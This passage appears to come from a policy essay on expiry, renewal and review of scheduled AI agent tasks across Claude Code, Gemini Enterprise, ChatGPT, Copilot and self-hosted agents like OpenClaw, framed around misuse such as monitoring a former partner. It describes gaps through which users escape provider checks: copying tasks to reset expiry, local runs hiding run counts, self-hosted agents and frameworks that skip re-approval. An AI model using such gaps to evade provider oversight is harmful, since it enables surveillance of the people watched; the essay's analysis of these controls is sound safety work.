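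The automatic expiry in Claude Code applies to loops, which are instructions that repeat during a coding session. According to Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule*, a loop runs one last time after seven days and then deletes itself, which limits how long a forgotten loop can keep running. A developer who wants a task to last longer can use a cloud routine, which runs without permission prompts.

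In Gemini Enterprise, Google's product for workplaces, scheduled agents fail unless the user refreshes them every 14 days. Google Cloud's *Schedule chat agent executions* says this protects the privacy and security of the user's credentials. One click renews every schedule, and the user isn't asked for a reason to continue them. That a large provider already requires this weakens the objection that nobody would put up with regular renewals, although office workers may be more patient than ordinary subscribers.

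The consumer products have looser controls. Google describes how to pause and delete schedules in Gemini Spark but doesn't mention expiry or renewal. Microsoft's *Updates to Scheduled Prompts in Copilot Chat* doesn't mention them either. Providers may well check runs in ways they don't publish, since describing the checks would help people avoid them.

### Copied tasks and agents at home

Users can copy tasks, which weakens any check that depends on a task's history. If someone copied a shared ChatGPT task, any expiry period would restart, and a reviewer would have no earlier results to check because the copy leaves them out. OpenAI lets users share paused tasks as well as active ones, so a provider that paused a task over safety concerns would also have to disable its sharing link and look for copies.

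The recipient may also have a different relationship to the watched person. If the man shares his task with a friend, the instruction still contains "my girlfriend", but she isn't the friend's girlfriend. The provider should therefore check the copy as a new request. Claude Code has a similar rule for some saved tasks. If a developer copies the task file to another project folder, the tasks appear in the list there but don't run until the developer creates them again. Anthropic presumably wrote the rule with software projects in mind, but it shows that a copy needn't inherit the original's permission.

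Tasks can also run on the user's own computer while a provider supplies the model. Anthropic says the Claude desktop app offers such tasks, and that the user sets the permission mode for each one when creating or editing it. If the computer was off for six days, a daily task runs once when the computer wakes. A provider counting runs would see one instead of six, though that one run may find everything posted in the meantime.

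With a self-hosted agent such as OpenClaw, the owner sets any expiry date, and no provider can ask about a task when it is created. If the agent uses a commercial model, the model's provider can check only the runs, and how much it learns depends on what the agent sends. A prompt that includes months of notes about one woman is much easier to judge than one that contains only a single web page and a request to summarise it.

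Santos-Grueiro reports that LangChain and OpenHands, two common tools for building agents, carry out an approved action without checking whether the approval still holds. Their users could add such a check, and a careful company might, but a man who runs an open model at home to monitor his former partner is unlikely to add a check that could stop him.
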